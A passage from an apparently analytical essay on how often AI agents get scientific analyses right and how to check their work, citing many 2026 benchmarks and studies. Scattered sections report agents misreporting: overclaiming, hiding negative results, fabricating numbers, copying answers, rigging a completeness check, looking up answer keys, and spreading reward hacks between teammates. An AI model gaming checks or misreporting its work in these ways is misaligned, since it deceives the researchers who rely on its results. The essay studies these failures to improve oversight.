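Moreno and colleagues compared nine of JFC's measured values with published ones, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low. Physicists obtain this width from how the collision rate changes with energy. If all nine analyses were correct and independent, the chance of at least one miss this large would be about 0.6 per cent. In their own report, the agents traced the error to their selection of events, which kept a different share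 at energies beside the peak than at the peak. The correction for this was imperfect, and the wrong value stayed in the results.

Eight out of nine is also less impressive than it sounds. JFC's Higgs signal strength was 1.20 ± 1.13, compared with a published 1.01 ± 0.41. That agrees with the standard theory, but it is also only about one standard deviation from no signal. The strength of the strong nuclear force came out 9.8 per cent too low, but still counted as a match because its uncertainty was about 17 per cent. Moreno and colleagues warn against reading too much into either match. The ALEPH comparisons are also lenient because the published values come from the same experiment, so the two results share much of their random noise. Two correct analyses should therefore agree more closely than their separate error bars suggest.

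The Higgs result shows how an analysis can change after the result is known. The first fit after unblinding gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. Its error bar is so close to the final one that the fit must have used most or all of the data, not the 10 per cent sample. The agent had assigned an arbitrary uncertainty of 35 per cent to the size of the largest background, although it had already measured that background from the data. When it used the measurement in the fit, the signal strength rose to 1.20.

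Moreno and colleagues count this as a mistake that the agent found and corrected on its own, and the new treatment is better. But the first fit's value of 0.34 was only about half a standard deviation below the expected 1, which gave little reason to suspect a problem. If that fit had returned 1.0, the agent might have kept the arbitrary uncertainty. A stricter rule would have required the agent to connect the background measurement before anyone saw the result, or to report both values.

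The agent also wrote a faulty goodness-of-fit test, which gave a p-value near 0.99 for every fit. When the agent later replaced it with a standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.065. None of the red flags that Moreno and colleagues list covers a fit that looks too good.

The reviewing agents caught a serious overstatement in JFC's most original result, a measurement of the Lund jet plane, which maps how jets of particles split. Nobody had measured it in electron-positron collisions before, so there was no published value to compare it with. The first draft claimed that the data excluded several simulation programs "at high significance". The agents found that this claim relied on an oversimplified treatment of correlated errors, and the final version omitted the claim.

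The agents often identified a problem correctly but put off fixing it, which Moreno and colleagues call the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. The most significant errors included a contaminated model of one background and a faulty covariance matrix, and the agents had listed most such errors as limitations. Other systems seem to behave in the same way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* tested eight models on 100 research tasks and reports a count of 660 for the failure category "Uncorrected-SelfAware", compared with 625 for overclaiming. A reviewer can therefore start with the limitations section and ask how much each item could change the result and why the agent did not fix it.

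### What the JFC results support

Moreno and colleagues argue that particle physicists underestimate what agents can do, and that most other systems confine agents to narrow, predefined steps. A typical analysis takes a student or postdoctoral researcher years. JFC took about ten hours for each, on a subscription that costs around 200 dollars a month. The results support the claim that an agent can take a standard analysis from a short request to a complete draft, but they do not show how often the draft is right, because JFC ran most analyses only once. The researchers repeated the Higgs request once each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The three Higgs results were compatible, mainly because all had large error bars.

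Moreno and colleagues present their results as demonstrations, not measurements. They insist that experts must check, understand and validate every AI-assisted analysis before it counts as science. In their view, a subtly wrong result that appears sound may do more harm than having no result, because people will trust it without good reason.

This validation could use up much of the time that the agents save. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) places JFC among the systems that write new code for each analysis, so someone has to validate the code every time. If an agent instead calls tools that experts have already tested, the reviewer only has to check whether it chose, set up and combined them correctly. *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (Hogg, 2026) raises the more fundamental objection that agents make human interpretation unnecessary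 and will lead to distrust of published research. JFC's pause for human approval answers part of this objection, but only if the person examines the analysis rather than just the summary.

### A reproduction under human control

Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) involved people much more often in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*. They used ChatGPT and Codex to reproduce a published simulation study of Higgs bosons at the CEPC, a proposed collider. That study calculates a quantity called I₃ from the directions of four muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. An I₃ above 2 means the particles are correlated more strongly than any local classical theory allows.

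The agent's first task was to read the paper, list every detail the paper left unspecified, and stop. It was not allowed to fill the gaps with unstated assumptions, and it needed permission before producing any simulated data. The team froze the definition of I₃, the event selection, the random seeds and the method for calculating errors before evaluating the final sample of 200,000 events. Checksums linked each result to the exact files used to produce it. The agent could explore ideas in separate branches, but only a person could approve a change to the frozen analysis.

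The agent's four values of I₃ differed from the published ones by 1.4 to 1.9 per cent, and nobody adjusted the analysis after the comparison. Gao and colleagues caution that the four values come from overlapping selections of the same events, so they do not count as four separate successes. The final sample also includes the 20,000 events that the agent had used during development. The analysis was not blind either, because the agent had the published paper on its computer. It had been instructed not to use the paper's numbers, but no technical barrier prevented it from doing so.

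Agreement with the paper also does not prove that the values are physically right. Quantum mechanics allows an I₃ of at most about 2.915, but two of the agent's values (3.03 and 3.09) and two of the published ones (3.09 and 3.05) are higher. Comparing the agent's values only with the paper's would not reveal this. The excess could come from random noise or from a detector that registers some directions more readily than others.

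After the reproduction, Gao and colleagues asked the agent to find out why the simulated detector changed I₃. An early test with 1,000 events pointed to muon isolation, a rule that discards muons with too much other activity around them. This step seemed to raise I₃ by 0.661, about a quarter of its value. The agent proposed control runs with a looser rule or none. The team then settled the definitions and enlarged the sample.

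Applying the final definitions to the same 1,000 events reduced the effect to 0.235 ± 0.273, so most of the apparent shift came from the earlier definition and not from a lack of data. Using 200,000 events reduced it further, to 0.043 ± 0.019. A second calculation, which used the muon directions as the detector would reconstruct them, gave 0.040 ± 0.019.

The small sample was especially misleading for the strictest selection, where it gave a shift of 1.457 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.411 to 2.612. Because the interval excludes zero, an agent that stopped there could have reported a significant effect. The estimate was based on 93 events, and the large sample gave a shift of 0.114, less than a tenth as large.

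The agent next investigated why muons fail the isolation rule. It checked whether nearby jets were the cause, but the distance from a muon to the nearest jet was exactly zero in 37.5 per cent of cases because the software had counted the muon itself as part of a jet. The agent therefore used the distance to the original quarks instead. Only 8.6 per cent of muons very close to a quark passed the rule, compared with 97 to 98 per cent of those far away.

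This evidence is strong for the link between quarks and isolation but weaker for the effect on I₃. The shift of 0.043 is only 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the agent singled it out as the largest of several steps. Gao and colleagues did not record how much time people spent on the project, so it is unclear how much work the agent saved.

### How independent a reviewer is

A reviewer is independent if it is no more likely to miss the analyst's mistakes than other mistakes. Giving a reviewing agent a new name and a new conversation does not guarantee this. In JFC, the analysing agent, the reviewers and the arbiter all ran on the same model. Withholding the method documents from the physics reviewer protects it from mistakes in those documents, but not from a misconception the model learned in training. Similarly, a second implementation of the code can repeat an error if both programmers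 work from the same faulty specification.

It also matters what a reviewer can inspect. The broadest evidence comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for less than 4 cents each.

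The journal's referees saw only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had openly described the limitation. An objection therefore gave the editor very little evidence about whether a paper was broken.

Reviews were much more useful when the reviewer had access to the code. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting papers and found that none did what it claimed. In one, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found that the benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy dropped from 91.7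 to 64.6 per cent.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A referee's objection is thus a good reason to run a test, but the label of major or minor is not a reliable guide to whether the test will overturn the conclusion. The study did not give the same papers to referees with and without code, so it does not measure exactly how much the code helps.

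Running the code did not prevent errors of interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that no effect existed. Many agents also shared a model family and therefore had the same blind spots. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

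Choosing reviewers from other model families should reduce shared mistakes, although different models can still learn the same convention from the same literature. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that MoltJournal chooses reviewers this way where possible. MoltJournal is an experimental journal for AI agents, introduced in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026). Torres also describes a protein-design team that gave one agent the separate role of reviewer, which helped, but the agents still shared assumptions. Keeping rejected work out of a shared record may also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 59 of 172 agents cheated on a programming test after seeing a teammate's cheat, although Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A reviewer had almost always rejected the teammate's cheat.

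Human reviewers bring knowledge that does not come from the model, but they may not have time to use it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that produced research faster than the paper's authors could review it. The authors estimate that a full review would take them months. Human approval can easily become a formality under these conditions.

For the supernova fit, the reviewing agent should therefore come from a different model family and receive the question, the original files and the code, but not the first agent's argument for its result. It should rerun the fit and test each objection it raises. The person who approves the result can then focus on the questions that agents handle worst, such as whether the data can determine H0 at all and whether the redshift column means what the agent assumed.

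## How often current agents get whole analyses right

How much checking an analysis needs depends on how often agents get the whole analysis right unaided. Researchers have measured this since late 2025, using published papers and open research questions. In the 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, had success rates ranging from zero to 98 per cent, largely because the testers defined success differently.

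### ReplicationBench and the models of 2025

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether seven language models can reproduce the results of 20 astrophysics papers, split into 111 tasks. The papers' own authors wrote most of the tasks. They estimated that an expert would need a few minutes for the easiest and several weeks for the hardest. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria (the answer is 864,268). In 36 tasks, the agent has to fit a model or do a Bayesian analysis, as in the supernova example.

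A script compared each submitted number with the published one. The paper set a tolerance for each number to allow for differences between equally correct programs, and a task counted as right only if all its numbers were within tolerance.

| Model | Average score | Best of several attempts | Tasks completed | Right without computing | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 88% | 5% | 40 min |
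| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 89% | 5% | 31 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 33% | 93% | 8% | 37 min |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 87% | 2% | 18 min |
| o3 | 16% | 31% | 76% | 8% | 5 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 69% | 6% | 18 min |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 61% | 8% | 2 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 22 per cent. It completed 88 per cent of the tasks, so about three in four of its completed tasks were wrong. (The abstract gives the best score as under 20 per cent, which fits only the difficulty-weighted average.) Counting only the best attempt at each paper raises its score to 39 per cent, so it could do many tasks some of the time, but a scientist without the published answer would not know which attempt to pick.

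Experts, including researchers who wrote the original papers, read the transcripts and found three main types of failure. The first was stopping too early. Agents had six hours per paper, but o3 and o4-mini often stopped within minutes, and their stated reasons, a lack of computing power or an impossible task, were wrong.

The second type of error was a wrong procedure. One paper studied the gas behind the broad part of a galaxy's light, which had to be separated from a narrow part that comes from different gas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet separated the two fairly well in the first task. In the second, it wrote new code that fitted only one part and recorded the broad part as absent, so later code treated it as undetected. In a later task, it combined quantities from both kinds of gas into a single estimate of the outflow. Ye and colleagues note that a non-expert might miss such errors.

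The third type of failure was technical. Some programs ran out of time or memory, and others could not read old file formats. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selection returned no stars. The model tried several times to correct the distances, then switched to a simpler selection that was wrong.

The models might also have memorised the published results during training. To test this, Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made the models guess every answer. The guesses were right 2 to 8 per cent of the time, so memory alone explains only a small part of the scores. Ye and colleagues caution, however, that this range is not a strict upper limit on the effect of memory.

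Copying was a bigger risk. Ye and colleagues removed the relevant results from the papers for their main test. When they left the results in, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19 to 46 per cent because it copied values despite an instruction not to. An agent that fits the Union2.1 supernova data can usually also look up the published value of ΩΛ, unless someone blocks its access to it.

Ye and colleagues downloaded all the data beforehand to spare the agents "uninteresting technical hurdles". The scores therefore don't cover the download step, where an agent can fetch the wrong release or an incomplete file.

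### Reproducing papers in 2026

Scores for older models go out of date quickly. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested late-2026 models on 93 tasks that involved reproducing papers from several disciplines. It scored each task against a rubric, a list of separate requirements that allows partial credit. GPT-6 Astra earned 59 per cent of the credit on average, and Fable 5.1 earned 58 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra scored above 90 per cent, the standard for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. It did best on modelling (73 per cent) and worst on validation (53 per cent), which suggests that agents are still better at producing a result than at showing that it is right.

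Scores varied far more between fields than between the leading models. Average scores ranged from 34 per cent for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84 per cent for computational materials science. Fable 5.1 refused about 12 per cent of the tasks, and its average uses Opus 5's results for those.

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) is a particle physics test with a purely numerical score. Its ten tasks come from four published searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. For each task, the agent receives the paper and public simulation software. It has to predict how many collisions involving a hypothetical particle would pass the search's selection rules and fall into each bin of a histogram. The papers leave out details known only inside the experiment, so the agent has to make sensible choices about them.

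The score measures the distance between the predicted counts ŷₖ and the published counts yₖ:

d = √[Σₖ (ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ yₖ²]

A run passes if d is below 0.33. This limit is lenient because a histogram with the right shape passes even if every bin is 30 per cent too high. Faroughy and colleagues chose 0.33 because it was the worst result a physicist got on the same tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 as an assistant.

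The agents worked without supervision, with two and a half hours per task and three runs each. They included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among the strongest models of spring 2026, but even the best agent passed only some of the tasks. The physicist also used Opus 4.7, so supervision probably explains much of the gap, although the agents' time limit may have contributed.

Agents were much better at the shape of the histogram than at the total number of collisions. Some calculated the production rate for the wrong process or particle mass, and others calculated a rate but did not apply it to the final counts. A plot with either mistake can look right apart from the numbers on its vertical axis.

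Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and logs of 364 runs to check where the submitted numbers came from. It traced them to a genuine simulation in 87 per cent of runs, found no valid result in 6 per cent, and judged the numbers fabricated in 6 per cent. Most of the fabrications came from Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the strongest models had almost none.

A pass from this judge means only that the numbers came from a real calculation. In one run that passed, Opus 4.7 noticed that the simulation treated an invisible particle as visible, and fixed the mistake. The corrected simulation did not finish in time, so the agent submitted the numbers from the faulty one. Moreno and colleagues point out that Collider-Bench provides controlled scoring, which their own single-run demonstrations with JFC lack.

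### Research without a known answer

When nobody knows the answer, a judge has to assess the work itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* assessed 800 runs this way, with eight combinations of model and software each attempting 100 tasks once. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 to smaller ones such as GPT-5-mini. In 70 of the tasks, the agent received only the background to a published study and the puzzle it addressed. The other 30 had a numerical target.

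An AI judge with access to the agents' files found these problems most often or close to it:

- In 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but did not change its conclusion.
- In 78.1 per cent, it claimed too much and hid negative results.
- In 69.0 per cent, it relied on circular validation, a test that its method could hardly fail, like a parameter recovery test that simulates its data with the code under test.

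One agent reported that a simple model forecast a building's heating and cooling load with an error 22.4 per cent lower than a neural network's. The network was hardly better than always predicting the average, so almost any working model would have beaten it. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened its abstract with the 22.4 per cent figure.

These percentages show how many runs had a given kind of flaw, not how many had a wrong result. The judge looked for 45 kinds of flaw and found an average of 16 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest, averaging 14. Some flaws would invalidate a measurement, while others, such as a thin literature search, might not affect it.

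*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* also compares the judge with three human experts on 50 runs. The experts confirmed 85 per cent of the flaws that the judge reported, and the judge, as mentioned earlier, found 81 per cent of theirs. If these averages also held for uncorrected flaws, the true share of runs would be

0.825 × 0.854 / 0.807 = 0.87

so the judge's errors need not make the agents look worse than they are. But agreement probably varies from one kind of flaw to another, and the study does not report it separately. It also treats uncorrected flaws as one of the less certain categories.

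Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend the scientists' own papers, and for what a successful follow-up had to contain. Nine agents, based on leading models of mid- to late 2026, then wrote a paper on each of 15 ideas. The agents had no time limit and could see all the requirements. Lee and colleagues supplied the original code and data, so this test also left out the download.

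None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers false or unsupported statements. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

Outright cheating was rare. The judge found hard-coded results in only two papers. By comparison, 90 papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Alfaqeeh and colleagues quote an example in which the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320. Similarly, a supernova report that claimed 10,000 MCMC draws after using 8,000 would fail the integrity check, but its estimate of ΩΛ would hardly change.

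Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. For example, Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of runs from the same program, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete despite the missing experiments. The agent kept relying on this check in later reviews.

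The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the model behind the best-scoring agent. It graded every paper four times, and Lee and colleagues used the majority verdict. In a sample of 52 papers, all four overall grades agreed for 86.5 per cent of the papers.

To check whether the grades were also right, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The study treats these comments as criticisms, so a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with them, which makes the agreement weaker evidence that the grades were right. The rubric covered 94 per cent of the major weaknesses that the scientists named, and the judge agreed on 83 per cent of those. Agreement was only 64 per cent on scientific quality and impact.

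The pass rate depends on which model grades the papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two disagreed on eight. If the same pattern held for all 135 papers, Opus 5.5 would pass about 50, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 21. This projection is crude because the 30 papers were not a simple random sample. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so bias toward its own work probably doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's lead.

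### When the answer key is wrong

A known answer makes grading easier, but the answer may be wrong, as some were in the scientific coding problems mentioned earlier. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in physics. Expert regrading showed that leading benchmarks contained broken evaluations and that models had nearly solved them.

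Wrong reference answers distort scores more as models improve. Suppose 6 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. If a model solves 22 per cent of the problems, the wrong references account for less than 2 per cent of its apparent failures. If it solves 98 per cent, they account for about three quarters, and its measured score is only about 92 per cent.

When an agent measures a quantity, the reference result used for grading must also match the question. An agent that correctly includes the systematic errors in ΩΛ would lose marks if the grader used Suzuki and colleagues' result with the narrow error bar, which covers only statistical errors.

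### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-6 Astra took part in two of these tests, and its results show how much depends on the task and the scoring.

| Test | What counted as success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Each separate integrity condition | 98% |
| Lee and colleagues | Each separate condition on the content of the research | 84% |
| Lee and colleagues | Every integrity condition | 73% |
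| *PAPERBENCHX* | Partial credit for reproducing a paper | 59% |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | More than 90 per cent of the credit | 14% |
| Lee and colleagues | Every condition of any kind | 0% |

Much of the spread comes from all-or-nothing scoring. According to the counts in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, each paper in *Into the Unknown* had to meet about 18 integrity conditions and 61 others. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8 per cent of the integrity conditions. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 18 in 67 per cent of papers (0.978¹⁸), close to the 73 per cent it achieved. The same calculation gives it about a 1 in 50,000 chance of meeting all 61 of the other conditions. Even an agent that met each of those 99 per cent of the time would meet them all in only about half of its papers.

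Lee and colleagues also tried a softer rule that required papers to meet 90 per cent of the conditions in each group. GPT-6 Astra then passed on integrity for 13 of its 15 papers, on completeness for eight, and on the scientists' criteria for success for four. Papers could therefore have some value despite a score of zero under the strict rule, but most still fell short of what the scientists had asked for.

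How often agents get an analysis right also depends on the kind of question. A well-defined calculation has one right answer, and the agent does not have to decide what to calculate. In a reproduction, the agent knows the goal but may have to guess missing details. In open research, it also has to choose the experiments and decide when the evidence is good enough, so it can go wrong in many more ways.

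Newer models usually do better, but not always. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 never passed the integrity check and Opus 5.5 passed it four times. Opus 5, released between them, met slightly fewer integrity conditions than Opus 4.8. Small samples also limit such comparisons. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on six of its 15, but two equally good agents would differ by that much by chance about one time in seven.

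Tools and documentation can matter as much as the model. Ye and colleagues used a simple setup without web access, so the same models might have scored higher in a full coding environment. In the hydrology tests described earlier, tools that experts had already checked raised the share of correct runs from 5 to 82 per cent. More running time is no substitute for them, since Lee and colleagues found that an agent's longer runs met no more conditions than its shorter ones.

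Agents probably also do better on familiar material. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers, and every agent scored lower on more recent papers. The study suggests this may be because training data contains less about newer papers, and because newer experiments need more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down.

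### Which rates apply to a routine fit

A supernova fit to Union2.1 has most of the features that raise success rates. The method is standard, the data date from 2011, established packages can check the distances, and the answer is known. The closest tasks are the 36 in *ReplicationBench* that involve model fitting or Bayesian analysis, but Ye and colleagues tested 2025 models and do not give a separate score for these tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* is better evidence of what late-2026 models can do, although reproducing a whole paper usually takes more than one standard fit.

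None of these tests directly measures how often agents get such a fit right, but a leading late-2026 model probably gets the value of ΩΛ right in most runs. Even cmbagent, in the eighteen-task study, came close to the published value in the supernova runs it completed. These results should not be extended to fits of newly released data in an unfamiliar format, where the agent has fewer examples to follow and no published value to aim at.

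A report can get ΩΛ right and still contain other errors. cmbagent's reports, for example, presented H0 as a measurement, an error that a score based on ΩΛ alone would miss. The integrity results from *Into the Unknown* are more relevant to someone who plans to publish the agent's text, although that study's tasks were harder. Its judge found at least one false or unsupported statement in four of the best agent's 15 papers.

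The download remains the least tested step. Agents in *Collider-Bench* had to find some of their inputs themselves, but they were simulating collisions rather than fitting a public table. Neither *ReplicationBench* nor *Into the Unknown* can show how often an agent picks the wrong release, accepts an incomplete file or overlooks the covariance matrix.

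## How much checking is enough

Nobody has measured how often agents complete a fit like the supernova one without any error between download and report. An analyst can still decide how much checking a run needs by working out which errors each check would reveal, how many are likely to remain in the runs that pass, and how much harm a wrong result would do.

### Which check reveals which error

In the table below, "yes" means that a check, done properly, should reveal most errors of that type. "Partly" means that it reveals only some.

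| Check | Wrong data | Wrong formula | Wrong noise model | Poor sampling | Prior-driven result | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row counts, value ranges, checksums | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limiting cases and hand-worked values | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Second implementation | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| R-hat and effective sample size | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
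| 100 recovery tests with a separate simulator | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Posterior predictive check | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Wider priors and a free offset | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Published reference result | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Audit of the report against code and logs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

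None of the checks in the table reliably detects wrong data or a wrong noise model. A heliocentric redshift looks like any other redshift, and a fit that leaves out a shared calibration error can still have an acceptable chi-square. A person's time is therefore better spent checking the documentation for the data and noise model than inspecting the chains, because R-hat and the effective sample size indicate fairly clearly whether the chains have converged.

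Agents that read the code can help find data errors. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), agents reviewed time-series analyses that people had already reviewed. The agents found data loaded in reverse chronological order and a likelihood calculated from simulated instead of real data, both of which the human reviewers had missed.

Combining different kinds of checks can also raise the catch rate. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted seven kinds of errors in a materials database. A check on whether related quantities in the same record were consistent caught 33 per cent of the errors, and a consensus check caught 58 per cent. All the checks together caught 81 per cent. Most of the missed errors had plausible values.

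### What a passed check is worth

In the earlier example of six steps with 95 per cent success each, 26.5 per cent of runs contain an error. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of the faulty runs and never rejects a correct one. Out of 1,000 runs, 735 are correct and pass. Of the 265 faulty runs, 212 fail and 53 pass, so the share of passing runs that are wrong is

53 / (735 + 53) = 6.7 per cent

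That is about one in 15. False alarms make a pass slightly less informative and a failure much less informative. If the check also rejects 20 per cent of correct runs, 8.3 per cent of passing runs are wrong, and about four in ten rejected runs are correct.

A catch rate of 80 per cent is optimistic for a reviewer that sees only the finished paper. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and had twelve AI systems review them. The best system, the team's own Skepthical, found 70.6 per cent of the errors. At that rate, 9.6 per cent of the passing runs in the example would be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence prompt found 11.9 per cent of the errors. At that rate, 24 per cent of the passing runs would be wrong, almost as many as with no check.

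The catch rate also depended on the type of error. Skepthical found 80 per cent of the numerical errors but only 47 per cent of the misrepresented citations, though the latter was by far the best citation result on the astrophysics papers. Its overall lead is less certain, because GPT-5.5 with concise instructions reached 68.9 per cent, which is not significantly lower.

Agents did not always use the tools they had. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code found 29 per cent of the errors and wrote no multi-line scripts to check the numbers. With detailed instructions, it found 61 per cent and wrote 21 such scripts. In both cases it never downloaded a cited paper, though it could have. An analyst should therefore ask for the saved output of each check, because recommending a check in the prompt does not show that the agent ran it.

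Reviewing agents rarely pass a paper without raising objections. On the 15 papers without planted errors, Skepthical raised 106 flags, about seven per paper. Only 2.8 per cent of them were clearly false, but someone still has to decide which of the others matter. Mathematical objections need the most care, because 30 per cent of those raised by the stronger systems on the astrophysics papers were false.

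### Checks that miss the same errors

Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of errors together miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent. In the example, only 1.4 per cent of the runs that pass both would then be wrong. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, 20 per cent of errors still get through, and 6.7 per cent of the runs that pass both are still wrong.

Real combinations fall in between. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 cases, but they all missed seven of the 100.

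All seven were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. In a supernova analysis, the equivalent is a report that never mentions the systematic errors. Checking the report against a fixed list of required contents is a better way to find such gaps than another general review. Pooling systems also produces more comments to sort through. The best system alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

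Panels of models that vote have a similar weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. It also cites a study in which 203 human reviewers found, on average, about a third of ten major errors. If the person who signs an analysis does no better, 19 per cent of the runs they approve in the example would be wrong.

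Auditing works much better with access to the provenance record. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from their research agent's project on variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored an auditing agent by F1, which is high only if the agent flags most of the altered claims and few of the others. The agent scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the record probably flagged very few.

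Queen and colleagues also gave eight people one hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four with the record and an auditing agent found 3.5 errors on average, compared with 0.25 for the four with only the paper and code. The difference is large, though the trial was small. Such an audit checks whether a claim matches the record, so it can miss a fit with the wrong exponent if the paper reports that fit as it was recorded.

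### Auditing a sample

A group that runs agents every day cannot check every run thoroughly, but it can audit a random sample. If a share p of all runs contains errors, the chance of finding none in 60 audited runs is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If 4.9 per cent of an agent's analyses contain an error, the chance that 60 audits find none is 5 per cent. Sixty audits without an error therefore put the error rate below about 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 clean audits. A single error among the 60 raises the upper limit from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent. These limits assume that the audits catch every error. If they catch only 80 per cent, 60 clean audits support a limit of 6.1 per cent.

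The limit applies only to similar tasks with the same model and software. Sixty correct fits of Union2.1 would provide little evidence that the agent can correctly analyze data from a newly released survey. The audited runs should also come from different requests, because 60 runs of one ambiguous request can all contain the same mistake, or all avoid it.

Random sampling estimates the error rate, but it is a slow way to find individual errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, reviewing the most suspicious 10 per cent of the records found 64 per cent of the errors, while reviewing a random 10 per cent would have found about 10 per cent of them. A group can review both a random sample and the most suspicious records, as long as it calculates the error rate from the random sample alone.

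### When another check is worth its cost

A check pays off if it costs less than the errors it is expected to prevent:

cost of the check < chance of an error × catch rate × cost of an escaped error

Suppose a wrong supernova result would take 40 hours to correct after the group has started to use it. If the chance of an error is 26.5 per cent, a check that catches 80 per cent of errors is worth up to 0.265 × 0.8 × 40, or 8.5 hours. Once the run has passed that check, the chance of an error falls to 6.7 per cent, and a second, independent check is worth about two hours. A third is worth less than half an hour. A second check that would miss the same errors as the first is worth nothing. For a quick plot whose failure would waste two hours, the first check is worth 25 minutes.

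*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this kind of rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to check financial figures in drafts by other AI systems. According to the prompt, looking up a figure took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. Sonnet checked more as the stated error rate rose, but its choices did not match the paper's theory. The person responsible should therefore set the amount of checking in advance rather than leave it to the reviewing agent.

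### Three levels of checking

The harm from an undetected error depends mostly on who will rely on the result. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Use | Required evidence | Provenance record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Row counts and value ranges, one value worked out by hand, R-hat, a plot of the residuals | The request, model name, code and data file | The person who ran the agent, who labels the result "exploratory" |
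| Shared within a group | Limiting cases, the right covariance matrix, a few recovery tests, wider priors, a rerun from the original file | Data release, checksums, software versions, random seeds, logs, a list of all runs | That person and a colleague who has reproduced the number from the record |
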